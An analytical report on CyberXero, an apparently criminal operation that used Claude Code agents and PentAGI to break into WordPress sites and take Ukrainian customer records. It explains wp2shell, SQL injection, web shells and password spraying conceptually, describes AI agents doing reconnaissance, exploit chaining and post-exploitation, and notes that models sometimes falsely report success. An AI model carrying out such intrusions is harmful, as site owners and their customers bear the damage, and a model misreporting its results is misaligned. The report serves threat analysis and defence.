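# CyberXero's use of Claude Code in the theft of 628,000 Ukrainian records

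## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

CyberXero is the codename for a Russian-speaking criminal operation that used Claude Code, an AI programming tool made by the American company Anthropic, while breaking into websites around the world and stealing more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organizations. SOCRadar, a company that sells intelligence about online threats, pieced the operation together from a server that CyberXero had left open to anyone with a browser, and described it in a report dated 6 October 2026. CyberXero ran two campaigns at the same time. The global campaign was an automated attack on online shops and on sites built with WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and its targets were access and payment data. The Ukrainian campaign was narrower and more manual. CyberXero picked out energy companies and utilities, including a heating provider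 in Kharkiv, and studied them in depth.

Most of the coverage repeats two figures that come from different campaigns. In one automated run of the global campaign, CyberXero got into 429 WordPress admin panels, the password-protected pages from which an owner controls a site. The 628,000 records came from the Ukrainian victims. The summary line of The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) gives both numbers in one sentence, which could suggest that the records came from the 429 sites, but the article traces them to four organizations.

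The 429 panels very likely belong to the global campaign, though this is a small inference. The Hacker News attributes them to a single automated run against 4,708 targets without naming the campaign there. But SOCRadar, in the passage the article quotes, calls the global campaign automated and the Ukrainian one manual, and the global campaign searched for WordPress sites.

A record is one entry in a database, and one customer may have several, so 628,000 records may cover fewer than 628,000 people. The Ukrainian article by Пушкар (2026) is headlined *Витік даних 628 тис. українців* ("Data leak of 628,000 Ukrainians"), which presents the number of records as a number of people.

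### Timeline

- July 2026: Attackers begin exploiting wp2shell, the name for a pair of WordPress flaws catalogued as CVE-2026-63030 and CVE-2026-60137. CyberXero, which used both, has been active since at least this month.
- 6 October 2026: SOCRadar publishes its report, *CyberXero: An AI-Augmented Initial Access Broker Targeting Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.
- 12 October 2026: The story reaches the English-language security press. The Hacker News describes the campaign as still under way.
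- 13 October 2026: Ukrainian-language coverage follows.

July is the latest plausible start date for the operation, and it may have begun earlier. It had at least two months, probably closer to three, before SOCRadar made it public.

The English-language articles of 12 October include Paganini (2026), *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records*, and Jungco (2026), *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Ukraine Data Theft*. The Hacker News and Пушкар both credit SOCRadar for what they report, so their agreement shows only that journalists copied the numbers correctly and does not independently confirm the event. In the headline, Paganini attributes the theft to the use of 51 AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with SOCRadar's description of the Ukrainian campaign as manual.

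This case is easy to confuse with a different one from the month before. On 11 September 2026, The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) covered an Anthropic report on an espionage group that had used Claude, the company's family of AI models, against Ukrainian government agencies and military drone makers. Anthropic considered its identification of that group consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking operation that the United States and Britain have linked to Russian foreign intelligence. SOCRadar, by contrast, classes CyberXero as financially motivated. The shared language, target country and brand of AI are not enough to treat the two cases as one operation.

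### What an initial access broker sells

SOCRadar calls CyberXero an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into computer systems and sells access to other criminals. A broker might sell a working administrator password, a hidden file that accepts commands, or a remote connection to a machine inside a company's network. Buyers include fraudsters, data thieves, and ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them. Breaking into thousands of systems is a different job from extorting one company, and a gang that buys access can skip the break-ins.

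The person who breaks into a site and the person who later does the damage may not know each other, and weeks or months may pass between their visits. A broker may already have access for sale to a site that appears to be working normally.

Criminals have used hacked WordPress sites in this trade for years. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks malicious activity on the internet, describes a group called SocGholish that breaks into legitimate WordPress sites and redirects visitors to pages that trick them into downloading malware, often disguised as a browser update. Since at least 2018, SocGholish has allegedly supplied other criminals, including the Russian group Evil Corp, with access to its victims. SocGholish targets the sites' visitors rather than their owners, especially visitors who open the fake update on an office computer.

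It can be hard to tell from outside whether an intruder is a broker. Recorded Future (2026), another threat-intelligence company, tracked a group it calls GrayCharlie, which also plants fake browser updates on hacked WordPress sites. It concluded that the group seems to be after data and money, and that it could in theory also sell access, though there was no evidence that it does. A broker can also make money in other ways. CyberXero's global campaign sought payment data as well as access, and the open server held data already taken from victims, which someone can sell or exploit without selling a login.

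### WordPress, its plugins, and two ways to control a site

WordPress lets people build and run a website without writing code. According to WordPress.org figures cited by Shadowserver, it ran more than 43% of all websites in June 2026, and it is especially popular with individuals, community groups and small and medium-sized businesses. Many of these owners have no security staff. The number of sites also makes WordPress attractive to attackers who want to break into many sites, since the same method may work on a large number of them.

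Site owners extend WordPress with plugins, which add features such as a contact form, a shop or a chat window. Thousands of outside developers write them, to very different standards. A plugin's code runs as part of the site and can usually reach the same database and files as WordPress itself, so a mistake in a minor plugin can expose the whole site. Ankura (2025), a consulting firm, reported a case from July 2025 involving Post SMTP, a plugin that handles email delivery. Over 400,000 sites used it, and a fault in its access controls left more than 200,000 of them open to takeover.

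One of the flaws CyberXero used was of this type. It is in Support Board, a WordPress plugin, and is catalogued as CVE-2026-4815. It allows SQL injection, which means an attacker can enter database commands in a field or address where the site expects ordinary input, and the database runs them. The flaws used in the global campaign were all publicly known. Once a flaw is public, an attacker only has to find the sites that still have it, and a program can do that searching.

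A successful break-in can give the intruder the admin panel, a web shell, or both.

The admin panel is where the owner writes pages, manages users and installs plugins. An intruder with full administrator rights can do whatever the owner can, including changing what visitors see, creating a spare account to return with, and reading any customer details the panel displays. On most sites the intruder can also upload a plugin. A plugin is a program, so uploading one lets the intruder run their own code on the server.

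A web shell is a small file planted on a server that lets an intruder run commands there remotely. The intruder sends a command in what looks like a normal visit to a web page, and the server runs it and returns the result. An intruder who controls a website through its admin panel can use a web shell to reach the server itself, within whatever limits the hosting company has set. That access may include configuration files, the database password, and sometimes other sites on the same server.

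A web shell is a separate file, so it keeps working after the site's owner has changed every password and updated the faulty plugin. Owners tend to underestimate how long it lasts. Brokers value it because access that ends at the next password change is worth less to buyers.

Counts of "hacked sites" also differ widely depending on which kind of access is counted. In one run, CyberXero broke into 429 admin panels and then gained deeper access by planting 32 web shells, and both figures count real intrusions.

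Criminals who attack websites in bulk commonly use web shells. On 11 June 2026, SOCRadar found another operator's home directory open to the internet, as CyberXero's was. It contained web shells, attack scripts and scan results. SOCRadar named this operator's campaign WP-SHELLSTORM.

### Claude Code and AI agents

Claude Code is an Anthropic tool that lets Claude models write code, run commands and carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Its usual users are programmers. The difference between an AI agent and a chatbot helps explain why the tool is also useful to someone stealing data.

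Chatbots and agents both use a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot's text goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. If the text contains a command, the person has to copy it, run it, and report any error back to the chatbot. An agent can run the command itself. The software around the model gives it a goal and tools, such as the ability to open files or run commands. The model's output specifies a tool and how to use it. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model produces another step. This cycle repeats until the task is finished, the model gets stuck, or a human stops it.

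Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a feature that fails its tests. Claude Code opens the relevant files, changes a few lines, runs the tests, finds a new error in the output, and tries another change. The programmer may approve every command or let Claude Code work unattended.

Much of a break-in consists of repeating the same steps. The intruder runs a scan, reads the results, picks the next command, and tries something else if it fails. This work takes more persistence than brilliance, and boredom and fatigue limit a human more than they limit a program.

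The Hacker News reported that CyberXero's setup had 51 specialized agents for tasks such as scanning, reconnaissance and activity after a break-in. Each agent is a language model with a narrow assignment and instructions for carrying it out. Many agents can share one underlying model, so these were not necessarily 51 different AI systems. The number also doesn't measure how much of the work the agents did.

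Criminals had used Claude Code well before CyberXero. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used it for reconnaissance, breaking into networks, moving between machines on the same network, and exfiltration, which means copying data out of a victim's system. The extortionist kept preferred methods in a file that Claude Code used as an ongoing guide. Anthropic found that Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into a network and which data to take. The stolen material included healthcare data, financial information and government credentials, and the ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000.

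That case came more than a year before SOCRadar's report, so CyberXero's use of Claude Code throughout an attack was not new. It also shows that a human can write the instructions and still leave important choices to the software, so neither "the AI did it" nor "the hacker did it" is an adequate description on its own.

The Claude Code program runs on the user's own computer, but the Claude model behind it runs in data centres. At each step, the program sends text to the model and receives text back, so a company that serves the model, such as Anthropic, has at least some opportunity to notice abuse. If a criminal instead runs a freely downloadable model on private hardware, no provider receives that text.

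### Cobalt Strike and PentAGI

The case also involves two tools from penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its systems and report the weak points. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for simulating attacks, and criminals widely misuse it to control machines they have broken into. PentAGI is a free, open-source system of AI agents that carries out penetration tests on its own. Users install it on a computer they choose.

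According to The Hacker News, CyberXero ran PentAGI on the server it used to manage Cobalt Strike, and PentAGI helped generate malicious files and carry out attacks. The Hacker News also reports that PentAGI used a language model through an AI provider's API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. This setup was separate from the Claude Code agents, which ran on CyberXero's main workstation.

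## What the exposed server proves, and who CyberXero is

SOCRadar found the operation because of a mistake by CyberXero. An open directory, a folder on a web server that anyone can browse, exposed the live working files of the Linux computer that CyberXero used as its main workstation. The Hacker News published the server's IP address and listed what the folder held:

- logs of AI sessions
- scripts with access tokens in plain text
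- attack tools
- reconnaissance output
- configurations for AI agents
- data taken from victims

Other attackers have made the same mistake. They often need to move files between machines, and a quick way is to start a small file server that shows a folder to anyone who connects. SOCRadar's *Operation Talked* (2026) describes an attacker who exposed 8,436 files by running a basic Python file server without a password. With WP-SHELLSTORM and CyberXero, that makes at least three operations SOCRadar studied in 2026 through folders the attackers had left open.

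A folder like this gives researchers a much wider view than a victim has, because a victim sees only the attack on its own systems. But the folder contained only what one computer held while SOCRadar was looking, and CyberXero may have deleted other files or kept them elsewhere. Anyone else who found the folder could also have copied the stolen data.

### What each kind of file can establish

An agent configuration shows what CyberXero intended an AI agent to do, but not that the agent ever ran or did the job well. If SOCRadar's figure of 51 agents comes from these files, it is the number of agents CyberXero configured, and some of them may have done nothing.

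Attack tools show what CyberXero was able to try, but they are poor evidence of identity because criminals and spies download the same public code. Code that an attacker has written or changed is more revealing. *Access for Sale*, by CloudSEK, another threat-intelligence company, examines the same exposed server as *Operation Talked*. CloudSEK found code there for exploiting at least a dozen flaws. Most of it was unmodified copies of public examples, and several copies still carried their original authors' credits.

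Reconnaissance output shows which systems CyberXero looked at, but a company's name in a scan result doesn't mean that anyone got in. The attacker in *Operation Talked* scanned or attacked more than 1.1 million targets, while SOCRadar counted nine breached Ukrainian defence and aviation organizations. For CyberXero, this difference matters most in the energy sector, where SOCRadar describes a lot of reconnaissance but some of the companies that CyberXero studied may have lost nothing.

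The access tokens could be the most useful files for identifying CyberXero. A token works like a password for an online service, and the company that issued it can often trace it to an account, and from there to a payment or a login address. But some of the tokens may be stolen, so a name attached to one could belong to another victim. In *Operation Talked*, SOCRadar found that the attacker had used a developer's hijacked credential to get into a victim's admin panel, and SOCRadar left accounts of that kind out of its attribution.

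Session logs are the best evidence that Claude Code took part in the attacks and was not just installed on the machine, because they can record what the operator asked for, which commands the agent ran and what came back. A reply from a victim's server is good evidence that a command worked. It is stronger than a closing summary in which the model reports success, since language models sometimes report success when a step has failed.

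Ordinary attack programs make the same kind of error, so one of the best-known numbers in the case, the 429 admin panels accessed, could be somewhat too high. The Hacker News reports that the automated run itself confirmed access to them. A program that tests logins usually looks for a sign of success in the page that comes back, but a site may return that sign for another reason. Researchers also let attackers into decoy sites to watch what they do. SOCRadar may have checked some of the 429 in other ways, but logging in to a stranger's site with a stolen password is illegal in many countries.

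The victims' data is the strongest evidence in the folder. Hundreds of thousands of consistent customer entries are hard to invent, and their presence on CyberXero's workstation means that someone copied them from the organizations' systems. It is slightly less certain that CyberXero did the copying, because criminals also buy and trade databases. A session log of the extraction would settle this, as would entries recent enough to rule out an older leak. SOCRadar counts exfiltration from four Ukrainian organizations as confirmed. The Hacker News also reports confirmed break-ins in Poland, China and the Netherlands, though a break-in doesn't always involve data theft.

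### The eight nodes

SOCRadar describes CyberXero's infrastructure as eight nodes, meaning separate machines or services with their own jobs. The Hacker News names these:

- **The workstation**, where Claude Code and its agents ran and where the leak occurred.
- **A provisioning server.** Provisioning normally means preparing new machines or accounts for use.
- **Monetization infrastructure**, for turning access or stolen data into money.
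- **Payload staging servers**, which hold malicious files until a hacked machine downloads them.
- **A scanner**, which searches the internet for suitable targets.

The server that managed Cobalt Strike and ran PentAGI is probably another of the eight. There were at least two staging servers, so these functions account for seven or more nodes.

Attackers have a practical reason to divide the work among several machines, since scanning and hosting malware attract complaints and hosting companies shut such servers down. If the scanning server is shut down, CyberXero can rent another and keep the rest. The attacker in *Operation Talked* was less careful and put the control software, a private network and the stolen files on a single machine in Moscow. CyberXero kept tasks more separate but exposed the workstation, which was probably the worst of the eight machines to lose because it held files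 from every stage of the work.

The number of nodes says little about the number of people. One person can rent eight servers in an afternoon.

SOCRadar probably learned about most of the other nodes from addresses and credentials in the workstation's files. If so, some of the labels are an analyst's interpretation of each machine's purpose. This matters most for the monetization infrastructure label, because it also supports SOCRadar's view of the motive.

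### The grounds for the profile

SOCRadar's description of CyberXero as a Russian-speaking, profit-seeking access broker makes several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

An attacker's language is usually the easiest thing to establish from their files. In *Operation Talked*, SOCRadar pointed to commands the attacker had mistyped with a Russian keyboard layout on, and to Russian messages inside the attacker's programs. Slips like these are hard to fake consistently over months of work. CyberXero's folder could be checked the same way, especially the session logs, because people tend to give instructions in a language they are comfortable with. The Hacker News quotes one of CyberXero's instructions to an agent in English, but that may be a translation, and many Russian speakers write to AI models in English anyway.

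Being "Russian-speaking" also doesn't make someone Russian or loyal to Russia. Millions of people in Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and elsewhere speak the language. Recorded Future (2023) described how the war had split Russian-speaking criminals in the former Soviet countries, with some declaring support for it and others opposed.

The global campaign is good evidence of a financial motive. CyberXero targeted online shops and payment data, attacked sites in many countries with little apparent interest in who owned them, and had infrastructure for making money. An intelligence service would have little use for the admin panels of hundreds of miscellaneous websites, though it might use some to hide the source of other attacks.

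The word "broker" is harder to justify, because a broker has to sell something. An advertisement on a criminal forum, a conversation with a buyer or a payment would show that, as would a later attack on the same victim by someone else. CloudSEK used this last test on the *Operation Talked* server and found that several organizations the attacker had broken into later appeared as victims of different ransomware groups. One of these organizations was Martec Marine, an Italian supplier of ship safety systems. The attacker forged a long-lasting login credential for its network in January 2026, and a group called Tengu claimed the company as a victim the following month. No sale or later ransomware attack appears to have been publicly traced to CyberXero. A broker would plant web shells on many sites, but a thief or fraudster might do so too.

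The July start date depends on which files survived, since an attacker may have deleted older ones or worked from another machine. Dates taken from a live folder also depend on when someone looks. SOCRadar dated the activity in *Operation Talked* from June 2025 to July 2026, while CloudSEK, studying the same server, described a record that ran into late 2026. Similarly, The Hacker News' statement in October that CyberXero's campaign was ongoing doesn't establish whether it is still active in December.

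### Profit or espionage

CyberXero's interest in Ukrainian energy is harder to explain if the operation was purely commercial. It manually targeted energy companies and utilities in a country at war with Russia, although its automated campaign could reach far more victims with less effort. A heating provider in Kharkiv, close to the front, would interest an intelligence service because access to a utility could help prepare a disruptive attack, and customer data can reveal who lives where.

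There is also a simple criminal explanation. Utilities hold large customer databases, and fraudsters can use the personal details in them to impersonate a company that people already pay every month. Someone who reads Russian, and perhaps Ukrainian, can navigate Ukrainian systems and judge the value of their data more easily than with Polish or Chinese ones. Access to an energy company might also sell for more than access to a small shop, which would justify the extra work.

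CyberXero's choice of tools points slightly towards crime rather than espionage. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) counts PentAGI among AI attack tools and reports that lower-tier and newer criminal groups were experimenting with such tools, while affiliates of leading ransomware operations such as Akira and Qilin mostly were not. Its example is WhiteArmor, a group that ran one of these tools on infrastructure tied to its own public website. CyberXero's open workstation is a similar mistake. But spies make mistakes too, and anyone can use PentAGI for free. The use of Claude doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic caught an extortionist using Claude Code and, in the separate case covered by The Insider, a group linked to the Russian state using Claude.

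Competent analysts can differ widely about this kind of evidence, as they did over the *Operation Talked* server. SOCRadar and CloudSEK list the same IP address and malicious file fingerprint, so they were clearly looking at one attacker. Both describe mass attacks across many countries alongside focused work against Ukraine. SOCRadar called it a Russia-linked espionage campaign, with 85% confidence in the link to Russia. CloudSEK concluded with high confidence that the attacker was an access broker, and thought a criminal contractor selling to state buyers best explained the Ukrainian activity. CloudSEK could not tell from the files whether a Russian agency had ordered the work, hired the attacker or bought the results afterwards.

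SOCRadar's two attributions seem slightly inconsistent. In *Operation Talked*, it listed manual work against a Ukrainian railway logistics company as a sign of espionage rather than financial crime. With CyberXero, it found manual work against Ukrainian energy companies and concluded that the motive was money. The two judgments can both be right, because the earlier attacker stole drone manufacturers' source code, which has few ordinary criminal buyers, while CyberXero took customer records and had infrastructure for making money. Still, Ukrainian targets and manual work aren't enough to identify a spy, even by SOCRadar's own standards.

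Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations for CyberXero:

- **What CyberXero looked for inside the energy companies.** Searches for customer tables and payment details suggest fraud. Searches for network diagrams or the systems that control equipment suggest preparation for sabotage, or for a buyer who wants that.
- **What happened to the access.** A forum listing or a ransomware attack would suggest crime. Access that someone held quietly for months, with no attempt to sell it, would suggest intelligence work.
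- **Who chose the targets.** A list of Ukrainian companies sent by another person, with deadlines or questions to answer, would suggest that CyberXero was working to order.
- **Where the money came from.** Records from the monetization infrastructure might show whether the Ukrainian data earned anything, and from whom.

Even these might leave a mixed answer. A criminal who sells access to an intelligence officer is financially motivated but also serves a state, and the sale may look like any other. Recorded Future noted in 2023 that other researchers or authorities had attributed some of the database breaches it was tracking to state actors, so an initial classification as crime can change. For now, profit is the better explanation of the operation as a whole, mainly because of the global campaign. The evidence for profit is much thinner for the Ukrainian campaign alone, and a Ukrainian energy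 company would be unwise to rely on the criminal label when deciding how seriously to treat an intrusion.

### How much depends on SOCRadar

Nearly everything known about CyberXero comes from SOCRadar, including the contents of the folder, the 429 panels, the 51 agents, the eight nodes, the thefts from four organizations and the profile. SOCRadar also gave CyberXero its name. Independent sources confirm that the WordPress flaws and tools such as PentAGI exist, but this doesn't show that CyberXero used them.

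SOCRadar has a commercial interest in the story. Its home page, *Extended Threat Intelligence Platform*, advertises monitoring of criminal markets, checks for exposed systems and AI agents that hunt for threats. *Operation Talked* ends by recommending the company's platform for tracking the campaign. A report about criminals with dozens of AI agents is good publicity for a company that sells AI agents to defenders, so SOCRadar has a reason to emphasize the AI and choose the larger numbers. It has much less reason to invent a theft, because the victims, the hosting company and Anthropic could all contradict the claim.

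SOCRadar's record on *Operation Talked* is fairly reassuring about the basic facts. CloudSEK described the same server in similar terms. In a passage included in SOCRadar's article, Azerbaijan's government computer emergency response team also said it had identified and investigated the server before its technical discussions with SOCRadar. CloudSEK in effect disputed the interpretation. If the same holds for CyberXero, the list of files and the existence of the stolen data are safer to rely on than the motive or the word "broker".

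The press coverage adds no known independent check of SOCRadar's account. As of early December 2026, no victim, Ukrainian authority or other research company appears to have publicly confirmed it. The lack of confirmation isn't strong evidence against the account, because a utility in wartime has several reasons to keep a breach quiet.

The most valuable confirmation would come from outside CyberXero's own files. GreyNoise's *Open Season on Kapibala* gives an example from an unrelated case. The company, which monitors scans and attacks across the internet, began tracking one IP address in early June 2026 because of the attacks coming from it, and later reported the theft of more than 18,000 sensitive records from a Western government. Companies that keep similar records of scans and attacks could search them for the address The Hacker News published. The owners of hacked sites could compare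 their server logs with the dates in CyberXero's files, and the four Ukrainian organizations could check whether the stolen entries match their databases. Anthropic may be able to match the session logs with activity on its own systems.

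## How the automated attack on WordPress sites ran

CyberXero's global campaign started with a list of websites and ended with a shorter list of sites that CyberXero could control. In outline, it probably ran like this:

1. A scanner searched the internet for sites running WordPress or online-shop software and collected their addresses.
2. A program, set up with some help from AI agents, went through the addresses and tried to get into each site.
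3. If an attempt worked, CyberXero had access to the site's admin panel.
4. On some of those sites, the program also planted a web shell.

At that point CyberXero had access it could sell.

Koudal's *WordPress security warnings*, a page for users of the WP Security Ninja plugin, lists the methods CyberXero used to get in: known plugin flaws, SQL injection, the WordPress feature behind wp2shell, and password spraying. Password spraying means trying a few common passwords on many accounts, so that no account has enough failed logins to raise an alarm. It requires no flaw in the software, so a fully updated site with a weak administrator password was also at risk. It isn't clear how many sites CyberXero entered by each method.

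### wp2shell

wp2shell is the more serious of the two named weaknesses because it affects WordPress itself. Tenable, a security company, notes that it works on a default installation with no plugins, and that the attacker doesn't need an account on the site. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls it the first critical flaw of this kind in the core of WordPress in nearly a decade.

The attack combines two programming mistakes. CVE-2026-60137 allows SQL injection. CVE-2026-63030 is in a feature that lets other programs send WordPress several requests in one message, and it can make WordPress handle one request as if it were another. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) explains that an attacker who uses both flaws together can create an administrator account, then run code by uploading a plugin.

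The full attack works only on releases of WordPress 6.9 and 7.0 from before the fix. Version 6.8 has the SQL injection flaw but not the other one, so some badly outdated sites were safe from wp2shell, though they probably had other vulnerabilities. According to Tenable, the vulnerable code also runs only on sites without a persistent object cache, a feature that speeds up busy sites and that small sites often lack.

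WordPress released the fix on Friday 17 July 2026 and forced automatic updates on affected sites. Searchlight Cyber, the company that discovered the attack, held back the technical details over the weekend to give owners time to update. It published them on Monday in a post titled *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (Kues, 2026). Kues had found the attack with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, for $25. Dealers pay the $500,000 in the title for a secret flaw of this type, but CyberXero did not need to buy this one because it was public.

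Other attackers were already using wp2shell by then. On 20 July, Ullrich (2026), in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, told WordPress users to "stop reading now" and check their sites. A day later the security company Field Effect described attacks from at least 13 IP addresses in several countries. The attackers had planted web shells, uploaded malicious plugins and stolen scrambled passwords, and their scanning had spread across the whole internet. The University of Toronto's *CanSSOC advisory* also reported several successful attackers and heavy scanning that led to nothing further. LinuxGlobal's *What Is the wp2shell WordPress Vulnerability?* adds that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, put both flaws on its list of vulnerabilities under active attack.

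With so many attackers using wp2shell, an owner who finds traces of it can't assume that CyberXero was responsible.

### The Support Board flaw

Support Board is a live chat and customer support plugin made by Schiocco. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-4815* explains that an attacker can use the flaw to read, add, change and delete entries in the site's database. A support plugin's database is likely to hold customers' names, contact details and messages. If it also holds the site's WordPress accounts, as is common, an attacker who can change entries may also be able to take over the admin panel.

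The attacker has to be logged in, but a low-level account is enough. Such an account may be easy to get on a site where any visitor can register to ask for help.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Support Board from Schiocco*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the corrected version to February 2025. MITRE's *SQL Injection vulnerability in Support Board* (2026) says the flaw became public on 9 March 2026, more than a year later. A site that was still vulnerable in July 2026 had therefore missed about 17 months of updates. This can happen because paid add-ons often update outside WordPress.org and so may not appear in the normal list of updates, as Koudal mentions in a warning about a different product.

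There is little sign that other attackers were using this flaw before CyberXero, which may be one of the first attackers publicly reported to have used it. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-4815* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, which knew of no attacks but judged that an attacker could automate them. The same page includes a forecast that gave the flaw roughly a 0.24% chance of exploitation within 30 days, so an owner who fixed only the flaws with high forecast scores would have left this one open.

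Wordfence's *Support Board <= 3.3.3* also lists a more serious flaw from June 2026, rated 9.8 out of 10, that lets an attacker gain extra privileges without logging in. It affects every version before 3.8.9, including the one that fixed CVE-2026-4815. The Hacker News doesn't mention it among the flaws CyberXero used.

### One run in numbers

The counts from the automated run were these:

| Count | What it measures | Share |
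|---|---|---|
| 4,708 | Targets that the program scanned | All targets |
| 429 | WordPress admin panels that it accessed | 9.1% of targets |
| 32 | Web shells that it planted | 7.5% of panels, 0.7% of targets |

These figures come from successive stages of the same run, so adding them would count some sites two or three times. Koudal reports that CyberXero installed its web shell as a plugin. This normally requires access to the admin panel, so the 32 web shells were almost certainly on sites already included in the 429. There may also be fewer than 32 sites with web shells, since one site can have several.

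The harm differs at each stage too. A scan alone usually does no damage, and any public website receives many of them. A web shell is usually worse than access to the admin panel alone, but the harm also depends on the site. An intruder in the admin panel of a busy shop can do more damage than one with a web shell on an abandoned blog.

On the other 397 or so sites, CyberXero got into the admin panel but apparently planted no web shell. Some of the accounts may have lacked permission to install plugins, some hosting companies may have blocked the upload, or CyberXero may have wanted web shells on only a few sites. Whatever the reason, CyberXero could still have sold the logins.

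The 9.1% success rate is surprisingly high, at least 40 times the rate in two other cases. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* summarizes Cisco Talos research on another attacker, who ran commands on 24 of 13,028 servers with a particular hosting control panel, or about 0.2%. SOCRadar recovered the results of a botnet that had scanned 272 million sites and collected administrator passwords for 606,591 domains, also about 0.2%.

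The most likely reason for the 9.1% rate is that CyberXero had already narrowed the list to sites that looked vulnerable, or had passwords for some of them. False positives may also have raised the count, so we can't infer from the rate what share of all WordPress sites CyberXero could break into. This was only one run, and a small one for mass scanning, so the campaign's total could be much higher.

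### Victims outside Ukraine

The Hacker News reports confirmed compromises in Poland, China and the Netherlands, but doesn't give the names or number of the victims or describe what CyberXero did on their systems. It is unclear whether these victims are among the 429 sites.

The three countries have little in common, which fits a program that broke into whatever sites it could. SOCRadar could confirm break-ins only in these countries, so sites elsewhere may also have been affected.

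### How a hacked site earns money

24 Канал's *Российские хакеры продают доступ к сетям, шпионящим за оборонным сектором Украины*, a Russian-language report on CloudSEK's research, describes a broker that earns millions by selling access to ransomware gangs, which want to get into company networks. A login for a small WordPress site is probably worth little to these gangs, because most such sites run on a hosting company's servers with no connection to the owner's office. A broker can still sell these logins in bulk to criminals who want the sites themselves or their visitors.

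Stealing payment data usually takes an extra step, because many shops pass full card numbers straight to a payment company and never store them. A thief who controls the site can add code to the checkout page that copies the card details as the customer enters them. The order still goes through, so neither the owner nor the customer may notice.

*AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a separate case from September 2026, in which a single operator used AI agents to break into 27 organizations. The more than 600,000 card records stolen in that case are separate from CyberXero's 628,000 customer records. According to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), the security company Gambit Security found card-stealing code on 19 websites, and about 488,000 of the stolen card records belonged to Americans.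 Gambit estimated that the AI agents cost between $3.13 and $79.31 per company attacked. At those prices, even a small shop could be worth attacking.

Criminals can also use a hacked site to infect its visitors, as SocGholish does. *100+ Ukrainian Websites Hacked to Install Lunex Stealer with ClickFix Lure* (Waqas, 2026) describes hacked sites that showed visitors a fake security check. Visitors who followed its instructions installed a program that stole their passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The article appeared one day after SOCRadar's report and also concerns Ukraine, but it doesn't establish a link to CyberXero.

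WordPress logins are valuable enough that criminals collect them in large numbers. When police in several countries acted against the SocGholish network in June 2026, investigators gave stolen WordPress administrator logins to Spamhaus, which tracks online abuse, so it could help with the clean-up. Spamhaus' *Operation Endgame* offers the list to the organizations it has contacted.

It isn't publicly known which of these methods earned CyberXero money, or how much.

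### What the speed shows

CyberXero planted the 32 web shells in 61 seconds. That time covers only this last step, but Koudal lists the scan, the 429 panels and the web shells in one sentence that ends with "in 61 seconds", which could be misread as the time for the whole run.

Nobody could work that fast by hand, so a program must have planted the web shells. But it could have been an ordinary script without AI. A script with a list of working logins can upload the same file to many sites at once. Criminals such as SocGholish were breaking into WordPress sites in bulk well before AI agents could do this.

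The speed is slightly more typical of a script than of an AI agent. An agent usually needs a few seconds to read each reply and decide what to do next, and installing a plugin takes several steps. Several agents working in parallel could have kept up the pace, but there would be little reason to pay for a language model to repeat the same upload 32 times. It would make more sense to have the AI write or adjust a script and then run it. CyberXero's session logs could show whether this happened.

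AI is more likely to save time before a run begins. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) notes that systems of AI agents built for attacks can reduce the time and expertise an intrusion takes. A language model can help an attacker understand a new flaw, write code that exploits it, and fix that code when it fails on real sites. But fast preparation doesn't prove that an attacker used AI. Field Effect found that scanning for wp2shell grew rapidly after someone published working attack code, which any criminal could copy.

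The attacker that Cisco Talos studied is a useful comparison. More than 200 of the 6,360 files on that attacker's server showed strong signs of AI help, and the logs covered scans of more than 650,000 systems. Talos found that AI had let the attacker try a wide range of targets quickly, but the successful break-ins used old flaws that already had fixes. Both weaknesses named in CyberXero's global campaign also had fixes, and the fix for Support Board was more than a year old.

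## What Claude Code did and what the human operator did

The 51 Claude Code agents on the workstation were for scanning, exploit chaining, reconnaissance and post-exploitation, according to The Hacker News. Exploit chaining means using several flaws together, as wp2shell does. Post-exploitation is what an intruder does after getting in, such as looking for passwords and moving on to other machines. CyberXero also used PentAGI, another AI tool, on the Cobalt Strike server.

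The agents' four tasks cover most of an attack, but the list of tasks doesn't show how often the agents did them, against which victims, or how closely the operator supervised. It is therefore not enough to conclude that AI did most of the work.

### Whether PentAGI used Claude

PentAGI works with models from several companies, including Anthropic, so it may have used Claude, but The Hacker News mentions only "an AI provider API". The evidence that CyberXero used Claude therefore concerns only the agents on the workstation.

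It is also unclear which victims CyberXero attacked with PentAGI. Cobalt Strike has little use on a small WordPress site at a hosting company, so PentAGI was probably more useful against organizations with their own networks, which could include the Ukrainian energy companies. If CyberXero used it against those companies, AI played some part in the campaign that SOCRadar calls manual.

### The attack stage by stage

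The Hacker News' account of SOCRadar's findings leaves a question open at every stage:

| Stage | What the account attributes to AI, other software or the operator | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | A scanner found targets. The operator selected the Ukrainian ones individually. | Did AI help to research the Ukrainian organizations? |
| Scanning | Claude Code agents and a separate scanner | How did they divide the work? |
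| Break-in | Claude Code agents combined flaws, and PentAGI carried out attacks. In Ukraine, the operator worked manually. | Did an agent or a script get into the 429 admin panels? |
| Exploring a victim's systems | Claude Code agents | Which victims did they explore, and with how much supervision? |
| Data theft | CyberXero took data from four Ukrainian organizations. | Did a person, a script or an agent copy it? |
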